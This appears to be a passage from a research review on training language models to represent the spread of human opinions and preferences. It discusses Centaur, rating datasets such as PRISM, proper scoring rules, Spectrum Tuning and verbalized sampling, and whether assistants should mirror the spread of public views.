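Experiments can record hundreds of decisions by one person. Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, or roughly 178 per person. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used Psych-101 to turn the base model Llama 3.1 70B into Centaur.

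Training left the original network unchanged and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size. The model went through the transcripts once, and its loss measured how well it predicted the human responses, excluding the instructions.

Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on new people in experiments from its training data. Centaur gave a typical probability of 64% to the response a person chose, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments (average negative log-likelihoods of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56). Some of Centaur's lead over the psychologists' models may arise because it could adjust to each person's earlier choices, while they used the same settings for everyone.

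Centaur also reproduced differences between people in at least two games. When Binz and colleagues had it play a slot-machine game, continuing from its own earlier choices, its scores had a standard deviation of 2.89, compared with 2.90 for people. In another game, some simulated players planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded, and some did both, the same mix found among human players. But both games were in Centaur's training data.

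Experiments outside the training data are a harder test. In their later work on Psych-201, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's average gain over its base model on such experiments was d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10, for a rough 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.48). What a model is trained on seems to matter, because versions of Llama trained for following instructions, role-play or reasoning predicted the choices in Psych-101 no better than the base model.

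Centaur did less well on SimBench. Hu and colleagues gave it a score of 8.54, which means its error was about 91% as large as that of a uniform guess. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model scored 16.56, and both scored higher than the base model. One of SimBench's 20 datasets, a collection of choices between lotteries, is also in Psych-101, so the test wasn't entirely new to Centaur.

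These results suggest that training on people's choices helps a model predict choices in other experiments, but helps less with estimating how a described group would answer a survey. Psych-101 consists largely of experiments on learning and decision-making, so it gives a model little practice at estimating percentages on request. Hu and colleagues add that Centaur avoided the weakness that instruction tuning usually causes on divisive questions, because it kept the base model's ability to represent divided answers. They suggest combining the strengths of both kinds of training.

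### Did Centaur learn shortcuts?

Some critics argue that Centaur predicts people's choices without understanding the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four tasks where Centaur had done best and changed the text in three ways. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always press J, or deleted everything except the person's choices.

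Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. When only the choices were left, it beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate responses.

The misleading instruction is a weak test because the rest of the transcript shows that the person isn't following it. Someone who has pressed the I key many times will probably press it again, so a good predictor of behaviour should give more weight to the record than to the instruction. Even with the instructions removed, the transcript also shows much of the task, including what the person saw and how many points each choice earned.

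The result from keeping only the choices is more worrying. People differ in how much they tend to repeat choices, and using this tendency improves predictions. But a researcher simulating a new experiment has no earlier human choices to supply, so the simulation depends much more on the instructions.

Other tests also count against using Centaur as a simulated participant. Musslick (2025) concludes that Centaur is a significant step towards predicting behaviour but cannot yet reliably simulate participants, which requires generating the patterns that experiments find. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers, a psychologist, and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's.

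A separate objection is that Centaur explains nothing about the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) asks whether Centaur's performance reflects how people think or only what it learned from its dataset. The objection matters to psychologists looking for a theory, but a model could represent people's differences without explaining them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* also criticises the model, but calls the Psych-101 collection a valuable resource.

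According to Pirolli, Binz and colleagues claimed in their preprint that Centaur was the first true unified model of human cognition, but toned this down in the published article. Their later result on new experiments is the best available answer to the charge that Centaur only learned the quirks of its dataset, but it is a partial one, because extending patterns in earlier choices would work in new experiments too. Liu and Ding concede that Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of their altered versions, and that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

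### Ratings from identified people

Developers collect millions of human judgements about AI answers, but a dataset that doesn't record who gave each rating can't show who disagreed with whom. PRISM, the source of the contested prompts in the Olmo 3 experiments, includes a code for the rater with every rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people had with language models.

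Before the conversations, participants described their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that the model whose answer a person rated highest continued the conversation, and the person rated two of its answers at each later turn. Researchers can therefore compare what people said they wanted from an AI with the answers they preferred.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta built a larger collection, Community Alignment. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), compares it with PRISM and with HH, an older dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

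| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

When several people rate the same prompt, researchers can see where they disagree. If each prompt has only one rater, researchers can't tell whether two people chose differently because their tastes differ or because they saw different answers. In 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment, the rater also explained the choice. These explanations could show, for example, that two people preferred the same answer for different reasons.

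### When all the candidate answers are alike

Identifying the raters doesn't help if the replies they compare don't differ in ways they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a model offers only secular replies, both groups must choose among them, and the dataset won't record that they wanted different kinds of reply.

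The formula behind reward models shows why extra raters can't fix this. Suppose a reply's score depends only on how religious it is, v, multiplied by a weight w for the group that is judging it. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−w(v_A − v_B))

Suppose the weight w on religiousness is 2 for religious raters and −2 for secular ones. If A is fully religious (v = 1) and B is secular (v = 0), the groups choose A 88% and 12% of the time, and a few choices from each group reveal the difference. If the two replies differ in v by only 0.05, the groups choose A 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, and separating them takes roughly 800 choices from each. If the replies are equally religious, both groups choose A half the time whatever their weights, so the groups can't be told apart however many raters there are.

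To find out how similar models' answers are in practice, Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday requests and had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between answers to them. For most requests, the answers differed on one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security (which researchers call survival values) to an emphasis on self-expression. They then had 21 models respond to the same requests and placed the responses on these scales.

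People's average choices were spread around the middle in every country, but the models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales. Some of the spread among people is noise, because each person saw only 20 of the requests, so their averages are based on few choices. But noise can't explain why people's scores centred on the middle and the models' scores did not.

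Zhang and colleagues had models produce four answers independently. On average, 15% of these sets of four included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised security. When a single prompt asked for all four answers and told the model to represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this second method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The models evidently could write these answers but rarely did by default.

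The researchers next tested whether more varied candidates make preferences easier to learn. They used PRISM's prompts with three sets of answers: answers that one Llama model wrote separately, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers that one Llama model wrote together. In each set, GPT-4o picked the answers closest to a chosen value, such as traditional values. The researchers then used these choices to steer two Llama models by prompting or further training.

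When GPT-4o compared the trained models with the originals, those trained with the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the comparisons, while those trained with either set of independent answers did little better than chance. Asking a single model for variety was therefore more useful for training than collecting independent answers from 21 models.

This is strong evidence that the choice of candidates can hide a preference, but the rater was GPT-4o simulating a person with one consistent value. PRISM's real raters may differ in other ways that its candidate answers do reveal, such as how much detail or warmth they like. Negatively correlated sampling also relies on the model to generate diverse values, so the candidates will still omit any view the model hasn't learned.

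### Interviews, opinions and choices

An interviewer can ask people to explain opinions that don't fit any prepared answer. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews cover life histories and reasons that a questionnaire would miss. They put the interviews in a model's prompt, without training the model on them. Interviewing as many people as Zhang and colleagues surveyed would take 30,000 hours. Detailed interviews also make speakers easier to recognise, which limits what researchers can publish.

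People's survey answers may also differ from what they do. A respondent can call education spending a top priority without paying for it, but a voter who supports it in a ballot may have to pay higher taxes. A model trained only on the survey answers could overestimate how many people would vote for the spending.

Models scored higher on SimBench's opinion surveys than on its moral dilemmas and lotteries, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a "value-action gap." But the comparison doesn't measure whether people act on their opinions, because the opinions and choices come from different people and concern different subjects. Many of the choices were also hypothetical, including those in the Moral Machine experiment, where people chose what a self-driving car should do in imagined crashes.

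Ratings of AI answers differ from opinions and actions. A rater may prefer a balanced answer about education spending while strongly favouring one side, and another may choose an answer because it is clearer. Training on such ratings could teach a model which answers different people like without teaching it what they believe. That may be enough for most designers of assistants, but someone simulating an election needs to know people's beliefs.

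### Who is missing, and how long the data last

Large datasets can still leave out most of the world. SubPOP covers only the United States. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, and that it excludes experiments that can't be expressed in text. Psych-101 also lacks information about individuals' ages, personalities and social positions. Psych-201 adds some of this information and covers more countries and age groups.

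PRISM includes people from 75 countries, but they were all English-speaking crowdworkers. Its balanced American and British samples contain 473 people, which leaves an average of at most 14 for each of the other 73 countries, far too few to show how opinions differ within a country.

Community Alignment has more people per country and four languages besides English, but it covers only five countries. For each country, Zhang and colleagues made a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They didn't balance these subsets by education or region, although they did so for their separate survey of 15,000 people. The dataset's raters worked through a data-labelling platform, and people who do such work may differ from others of the same age and gender. Reweighting can't add the views of people who never took part, though it can correct the balance between groups in a dataset.

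Opinion data also go out of date at different rates. A president's approval can change within months, and Pew's twins reproduced an approval figure that was about a year old. Attitudes to risk may change much more slowly. SubPOP's tests don't measure this problem. Pew numbers its surveys in order, and SubPOP's training questions come from surveys 61 to 132, but some of its test questions come from survey 26, on firearms, so the model was partly predicting earlier opinions from later data. Suh and colleagues leave changing opinions as an open question.

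Web text is the easiest of these sources to update, but it has the least reliable mix of people. A representative survey takes time and money to repeat. Dating every training record would let a model learn how opinion has changed, but tracking opinion after the last survey would still require new answers from people.

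## Which training objectives would preserve the variation?

A developer with a good record of people's answers can still train a model that ignores most of them. The result depends on how training scores the model against that record. Some scoring methods reward the model most for giving each answer as often as people do, and others for always giving the majority's answer.

### Proper scoring rules

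Suppose each training example is one American's answer to the education question, picked at random. The log score is negative log-likelihood with the sign reversed, so higher is better. If the public's shares are pᵢ and the model's probabilities are qᵢ, the expected score is Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. A model that used the public's own shares would beat this by

Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≥ −Σ pᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = 0

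The inequality holds because ln x is never greater than x − 1. The last sum is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Since ln x equals x − 1 only when x is 1, the lead disappears only if every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Language models also train on this score when they learn to predict text.

The agreement reward, which is 1 when the model's answer matches a random American's, isn't proper, because it changes a model that already matches the public's shares. A model computes a number for each answer, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities. As an answer's logit rises, the expected log score changes at the rate pᵢ − qᵢ, where pᵢ is the public's share for that answer and qᵢ is the model's probability. When the two match, this rate is zero for all four answers, so training on the log score leaves the model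 unchanged. Expected agreement changes at the rate qᵢ(pᵢ − A), where A is the model's average agreement, currently 0.41. This rate is +0.067 for "top priority" and negative for the other answers, so training on agreement shifts the model towards the majority's answer until the model gives it almost every time.

A small change repairs the agreement reward. Let the model answer twice, pay it 1 for each answer that matches the random American's, and deduct 1 if its two answers match each other. The expected total is

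2 Σ pᵢqᵢ − Σ qᵢ² = Σ pᵢ² − Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

which is highest when q equals p. This is a version of the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that weather forecasters have long used.

| Model's answers | Agreement reward | Two-answer score | Log score, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public's own shares | 0.41 | 0.41 | −1.49 |
| Uniform guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| "Top priority" 97% of the time, 1% for each other answer | 0.53 | 0.11 | −3.09 |
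| Always "top priority" | 0.54 | 0.08 | −∞ |

The two-answer score needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities, so a developer could use it in reinforcement learning. But it also needs a way to decide whether two answers match, which is easy for survey answers and hard for short stories.

The prompt determines which ability these scores train. If the prompt contains only the question, the model scores best when its probability for each answer matches the share of people in the nation who give that answer. If the prompt describes a group, the best probabilities match the shares within that group, and if it contains a person's earlier answers, they are the best forecast for that person. In all three cases, training changes the probabilities from which the model samples. A developer could instead apply the log score to percentages that the model writes out, which would train it to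 describe the spread of answers but not necessarily to sample from it.

### Small models and survey answers

A proper scoring rule guarantees the right result only at its optimum, which a model with limited data won't reach. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied how quickly models approach it. They measure variety by the matching rate, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. They prove that a model's matching rate can differ from the public's by at most √KL(p‖q), the square root of the amount by which its expected log score falls short of the best. On the education question, where the public's matching rate is 0.41, a model that falls short by 0.01 must have a matching rate between 0.31 and 0.51.

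The reverse isn't true, because a model can have the right matching rate, like the right entropy, and still favour the wrong answer.

Skobelev and colleagues then trained four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on individual answers from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described the respondent's demographic group. Before training, three of the models had typical matching rates 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as people's. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys.

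Training on smaller amounts of data sometimes moved a model further from the human rate. One Qwen model started close to that rate, rose to 2.2 times it on the General Social Survey early in training, and then recovered. When the same four models were trained on people's solutions to programming problems, two started out writing more varied programs than people did, and training made their programs less varied. The log score therefore moves a model towards the variety in the data, whether the model starts with more variety or less.

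Jo used the log score to train the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, already tuned to follow instructions, on the share of the public that chose each answer to Pew questions. This small workshop study also compared training with changing the model's temperature, which takes less compute.

| Method | Average Wasserstein distance from the public |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
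| Training, on questions the model had not seen | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The last row isn't a usable method, because Jo chose each question's temperature by looking at the public's answers to it, but it helps diagnose the error. Even the ideal temperature removed only about half of the untrained model's error, so much of the rest must come from something other than answers that are too concentrated or too spread out.

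Changing the temperature cannot correct a wrong ordering of the answers. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the larger of two probabilities stays larger. The model that swaps the two largest shares, for example, puts 34% on "top priority" and 54% on "important". A low temperature concentrates its answers on "important", and a high one brings all four answers towards 25%. No temperature raises "top priority" above about 34%, and the best choice, around 1.2, improves the log score only from −1.62 to −1.61 bits. Training can change the order because it can adjust each answer's probability separately.

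Jo also tried open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something other than books that people read. Training helped less on these. The average total variation distance on unseen questions was still 0.67, about 0.07 lower than before training. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30% to 20%.

Training on these short answers damaged the model's creative writing. The model cut off about one in three stories before the end and left the punchlines off its jokes, although the jokes were more varied. Jo suggests that the model had learned to stop early. Training on the survey questions left free-form answers unchanged, but made the model less accurate on multiple-choice exams in almost all of the 15 subjects tested.

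A model this small has little spare capacity, so a larger one might lose less. Suh and colleagues had already achieved similar gains on surveys using models with up to 70 billion parameters. These studies improve a model's ability to sample from a group's answers, but they don't test whether it can predict an individual member's answers.

### Spectrum Tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains models on more than 40 sources of data in which answers vary, including opinion surveys, people's ratings of chatbots, poems and random draws from numerical distributions. Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by many answers in random order. For a survey, these might be one person's replies to a series of questions.

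The training loss is the log score on the answers alone, as in Centaur. When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it scores best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. For later answers it can also use the earlier ones, so it scores best by adapting to the person or source that produced them. The researchers go through the data only once, to keep the model from memorising particular answers.

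They applied the method to base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, and tested the models on sources left out of training. The figures below are averages over the three families.

| Test | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target distribution (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers in 100 attempts, given a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
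| The same, given a description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Loss when predicting one person's World Values Survey answers | 1.60 | 3.40 | 1.42 |
| Accuracy when predicting one person's World Values Survey answers | 41.6% | 40.1% | 42.9% |

Spectrum tuning most clearly improves sampling. A base model often fails to follow the request, and an instruction-tuned model follows it but repeats itself. A spectrum-tuned model follows it fairly reliably and repeats itself less than the instruction-tuned model. Its gain over the base model in matching distributions is smaller and less consistent, with 10 improvements, 10 ties and one loss in 21 comparisons.

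Spectrum Tuning hardly changes how accurately a model predicts a person's answers, but it lowers the loss well below the instruction-tuned level. This means the model mostly guesses the same answers but assigns them more realistic probabilities.

The training data matter as well as the objective, because a model trained with a proper scoring rule can't learn a spread that the data don't contain. When Sorensen and colleagues trained on about 3,900 examples from tasks that test knowledge and ability, the distance from the target distributions was 0.111, worse than for the base models without this training. Training on the same number of examples from their own collection gave a distance of 0.086.

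The other experiment started from instruction-tuned models instead of base models. The distance fell to 0.069, the same as with base models. About 39,000 examples were enough to bring the variety back, so instruction tuning had evidently not destroyed what the models needed to represent varied answers.

Spectrum tuning makes models less useful as assistants. On standard tests with a single correct answer, spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned models and about as well as base models. They also often ignored instructions such as "in five words". They produced more usable and distinct answers than both other kinds of model on one set of 100 open-ended requests, but did no better than the base model on another set. The researchers did not try the method on models larger than 14 billion parameters, though they expect further gains from better settings and scale.

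### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt without changing the model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. A user can also get more unusual answers by asking only for those with a probability below 10%.

The researchers trace the problem to raters who prefer familiar text. They model a rater's score as the true quality of an answer plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Putting this score into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives

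π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

If two equally good answers received equal rewards, training would keep their ratio the same as in the base model. With a positive α, training would increase the share of the answer that the base model already gave more often. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found values of 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. If a base model matched the public's shares on the education question and α were 0.57, the trained model would answer "top priority" 64% of the time when β is 1 and 96% when β is 0.1, even if all four answers were equally good.

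Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Raters may prefer typical answers because they are clearer, in which case α partly measures a real difference in quality. The estimate is evidence that raters prefer typical text, but it can't show that this preference is the main cause of mode collapse.

Asking for a set of answers, as verbalized sampling does, avoids some of this pressure because a typical response to such a request contains several different answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems differed in meaning, using a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The base model scored 45%. After preference training, the model scored 11% with an ordinary request and about 30% with verbalized sampling, or about two-thirds of the base model's score. Across creative tasks and models, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests.

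Much of this gain may come from asking for several answers, whether or not the model also gives probabilities. People rated the variety of pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, and the averages were 1.83 for ordinary requests, 2.93 for a list without probabilities and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, in the same order) and stories (2.74, 2.76 and 3.06). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o's coverage after 50 answers was 90% when it gave only the answers and 84% when it also gave probabilities.

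Some evidence suggests that the method also makes models behave more like people. Zhang and colleagues gave models the personas of participants in a real experiment and had another model try to persuade them to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the distribution of donations was closer to the human one, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model that the researchers had trained on the human conversations.

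In another test, the model was asked for things like "name a US state", and the method brought the frequency of each answer closer to its frequency in web text. But web text mentions some states more often than others for reasons that have little to do with people's preferences.

Verbalized sampling mainly produces more varied output from the range of answers a model has already learned. It does not correct errors in what the model has learned, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it can predict individual opinions. The basic version lowers quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and users pay for five answers even when they need only one. It is the only method in this section whose developers tested it on leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

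### Rewards that vary from person to person

Developers can also build variety into reinforcement learning. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) lists several methods, including a bonus for answers that differ from one another and preference training that favours rare but good answers. These methods encourage variation without specifying how much, so they don't aim to match any particular population. GX-Chen and colleagues, in their work on reward uncertainty, add that a diversity bonus can rank a varied set of poor answers above a more uniform set of good ones.

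One alternative training objective accounts for the fact that a request rarely reveals what the user wants. Training draws a reward function at random, which could represent one person's taste. The model gives several answers and is rewarded only for the one that scores highest under that function. Repeating the answer most people prefer therefore doesn't increase the reward, but including an answer that suits someone else might.

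Suppose each of the four reward functions for the education question accepts only one answer and is as common as the view it represents. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimum then gives these shares.

| Answers the model gives per request in training | Top priority | Important | Lower priority | Should not be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 61% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
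| 4 | 50% | 42% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 35% | 32% | 20% | 13% |
| The public | 54% | 34% | 8% | 4% |

With one answer, the method reduces to the agreement reward. With two, it leaves out the two smallest groups, and with ten it gives them several times their real share. It matches the public exactly only in special cases, such as when all the views are equally common, because the objective rewards a small set of answers that includes one to suit each person. That is sensible for an assistant offering its user a choice of slogans, but wrong for a simulated survey.

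With two answers, the method's reward differs from a proper scoring rule by only one term. Both the best-of-two reward and the two-answer score described earlier add 1 for each answer that matches the person's. The best-of-two reward subtracts 1 if both answers match, while the two-answer score subtracts 1 whenever the model gives the same answer twice, whether or not it matches. Switching to the two-answer score moves the optimum from 61, 39, 0 and 0 to the public's shares.

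GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on toy problems and on mathematics, using a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. In one experiment, each of four reward functions accepted correct solutions in a different length range. Ordinary training mostly produced solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters, while the new method covered all four ranges without losing accuracy. The preserved accuracy is encouraging, but length is much easier to specify than taste, and the experiments included no data on human opinions. To apply the method to values, a developer would first need a realistic set of reward functions, which requires ratings from identified people.

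### Several value systems in one society

One way to build such a set is to learn it from people's choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that members of a society largely agree on what promotes each value but disagree on how much each value matters. For the education question, two people might agree that more spending would widen opportunity and add to the national debt, but weigh these effects differently.

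The method learns one shared score for each value and sorts people into groups, each with its own set of weights. A person's overall score for a course of action is the weighted sum of its scores for each value. People compare two courses of action at a time, both overall and on each value. The algorithm then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best explain their choices and adjusting the scores and weights. It also learns how to act on behalf of each group, collecting new comparisons as it does so.

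The researchers tested this in two small simulated worlds. In one, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and in the other, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The learned groups matched 96.8% of their members' choices between pairs in the first world and 90.8% in the second, compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for an existing method. In the second world, the algorithm represented 14 different sets of weights with four to six groups.

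All the "people" were computer programs, 15 in one world and 28 in the other, whose choices followed the kind of weighted sum that the method assumes. Real people may also disagree about facts, such as whether extra money would improve schools, and weights can't express that kind of disagreement. The experiments did not use language models and were far smaller in scale than current assistants.

If the approach did carry over, it would mainly help predict a person's preferences from their group. A developer could also reproduce differences between groups by choosing a group at random in proportion to its size, but the members of each group would all share one outlook. The approach also requires extra questions about each value, because ordinary preference data record only which answer a person liked better.

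### Training separate simulators

A developer could keep an assistant as useful as it is by leaving it unchanged and training a separate model to simulate people. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the two goals may conflict so deeply that developers will need specialised models for each, or a way to combine them when a user makes a request.

The idea has a precedent in Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Jo describes it, several community models each represent one part of the population, and another model combines their outputs. To match a whole population, the system weights each community by its size, for instance by the numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

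Jo objects that this assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to check. A correct national total isn't enough to show this, because errors for different groups can cancel out, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example.

Training a separate module for each group seems to reduce mode collapse, where a model gives the same answer every time. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares persona prompts with OpinionGPT, which is trained this way. The study used 193 survey questions and ten groups, including liberals, Germans and women. Persona prompts collapsed in 98 of the 1,930 combinations of question and group, and OpinionGPT did so in 25. That doesn't show that OpinionGPT's answers were closer to those of real people. OpinionGPT also did much better for some groups than for others, with no collapsed questions for Americans and seven for Germans.

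A company could build a simulator by adding a small set of parameters to an existing model and training only those, as Skobelev and colleagues did, and as Binz and colleagues did for Centaur. It could switch the added parameters on for simulations and off for ordinary conversations, which would leave the assistant's abilities intact. It could also train separate sets for different countries, or replace a set when new survey results arrive, without retraining the assistant.

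Companies are better placed than outsiders to apply these methods to the strongest models, because they have the base versions and the weights. Spectrum Tuning worked almost as well when it started from instruction-tuned models, so a company might not need to return to the base model. It is still unclear whether these methods work as well on a leading model. Larger models already contain more information about how groups divide in opinion, so training might need to add less of that information and do more to change how the models sample.

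A separate simulator would be most useful to researchers and pollsters. Someone who asks the assistant for a story would still get its usual plot, unless the assistant drew on the simulator for ideas. The assistant could also query the simulator when a user asks how people feel about an issue, then report the percentages. That would improve its answers about disagreement without making its own opinions vary between conversations.

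## Should a model's answers mirror the spread of human preferences?

Some training methods bring a model's answers closer to the public's, but whether a developer should use them depends on what the model is for. Matching the population is clearly the right aim for a model that pollsters use to simulate the public. It is less clear that it's the right aim for an assistant that helps one person or a system whose advice affects many people.

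### Simulators of people

A simulator has to reproduce views that its developers consider mistaken or offensive. Pew's Opus 4.6 twins left out the 11% of adults who want abortion to be illegal in all cases, and filtering out unreasonable views would deliberately create the same kind of error. A forecast of opinion may not need a simulator, since a model can state the percentages.

A close match to human answers can also be misleading. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) examines ways to stop simulated respondents from favouring answers that sound good to others. It warns that a better match may come from knowledge of a group or merely from pushing the answers towards a plausible target. On the questions where it could compare social desirability with political leaning, the answer that sounded good was also the more left-leaning one, so the correction moved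 the simulated public to the right whether or not it improved the model's knowledge of the real public.

### The case for a mirroring assistant

An assistant that mirrored the spread of human preferences would express minority views in proportion to how many people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues argue that training on average preferences treats differences between people as noise when they are information, and that many societies value accepting competing views for its own sake.

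Mirroring would also put less pressure on people to think alike. Suppose that each year a fraction a of the public adopts whatever answer the assistant gives. If p is a view's share of the public and q is its share of the assistant's answers, the next year's share is

(1 − a)p + aq

With *a* at 10%, an assistant that always says "top priority" raises that view's share from 53.8% to 58.4% in one year and 84% in ten. Opposition to any increase falls from 3.9% to 1.4% over the ten years. If the assistant mirrors the public, *q* equals *p* and opinion doesn't change. Opinion also wouldn't change if the assistant described every view and persuaded nobody. If the assistant kept using shares from a 2018 survey, it would pull opinion back towards those shares.

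Mirroring gives minority views fair weight across all users, but each user sees only one reply, so no one user gets a fair picture. Someone who asked a mirroring assistant the education question twice would get two different answers 59% of the time, with no sign of which was the common view. An assistant can give a fair picture in a single reply by reporting the split and explaining the main reasons on each side.

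Mirroring also spreads mistakes. If 5% of people believed that a dangerous home remedy cured infections, the assistant would recommend it in about 50,000 of every million replies on the subject.

Variety does less harm in stories and slogans, where different users can safely get different answers. Even there, a model doesn't have to produce plots in proportion to their popularity. A user who wants an unusual story is better off choosing from a few distinct options than relying on a small chance of getting the right one.

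### Who decides which views are reasonable?

Defenders of mirroring can reply that the assistant should sample only from reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this to prevent harmful answers. They also set aside questions with a correct answer, defined as one that can be conclusively verified or that the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept. Verification would rule out the home remedy. Agreement is a weaker test, because large majorities can be wrong. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies once considered slavery appropriate.

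Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the reasonable views by surveying people for answers, grouping similar ones, and then either polling on which are reasonable or setting a minimum level of support. On the education question, "should not be done" had a 3.9% share, so a 3% minimum would include it but a 5% minimum would exclude it. With a 4% minimum, the result would be uncertain because the sampling error on that share is about one percentage point either way. Support is also a poor guide to harm, since a minimum would admit a popular prejudice and exclude a sound new argument.

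Wu and Bodhwani don't require the reference views to reflect how common each one is, but someone still has to collect them or check that they are defensible. The people who check them therefore have much of the power to set the limit. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) proposes a system that would at least make the use of this power visible. It would record which claims it excludes, the rule it applied, and whether a policy, an expert authority or a human reviewer made the decision. People could then challenge the decision, although the record wouldn't show who was right.

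For political questions, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes judging an answer by whether people on both sides approve of it. The paper allows a neutral assistant to persuade people, because an assistant that never did would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. It also notes that when the arguments for one side get stronger, the other side is likely to find the answer less fair. An assistant trained for balanced approval could therefore learn to weaken good arguments.

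Approval may also conflict with covering the full range of views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderate negative correlation between how many legitimate viewpoints models cover and how politically neutral they are.

### Whose preferences count?

The choice of population matters most when a system's advice affects many people. Democrats and Republicans would give the system different advice on the education question, and the survey didn't include the children who attend the schools. Ratto and colleagues argue that choosing among such populations is a policy decision rather than a statistical one. Other possible populations include local communities, experts, historically marginalised groups and everyone who uses the system.

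Leibo and colleagues also object that surveys record existing inequalities. They cite research by Babcock and colleagues, who found that women are more often asked to do necessary but unrewarding work, and more often agree to it. A simulator of office life should reproduce that pattern, but a system that assigns work should not, because doing so would keep the burden on women.

Ratto and colleagues propose weighting views by expertise, fairness and people's roles as well as by how common they are. They would also show users the weights. Suppose that 30% of adults have school-age children, and that 70% of these parents and 47% of other adults support "top priority". Counting each parent twice would raise overall support for "top priority" from 54% to 58%. No survey can show that parents deserve double weight, so someone would have to defend that choice to everyone else.

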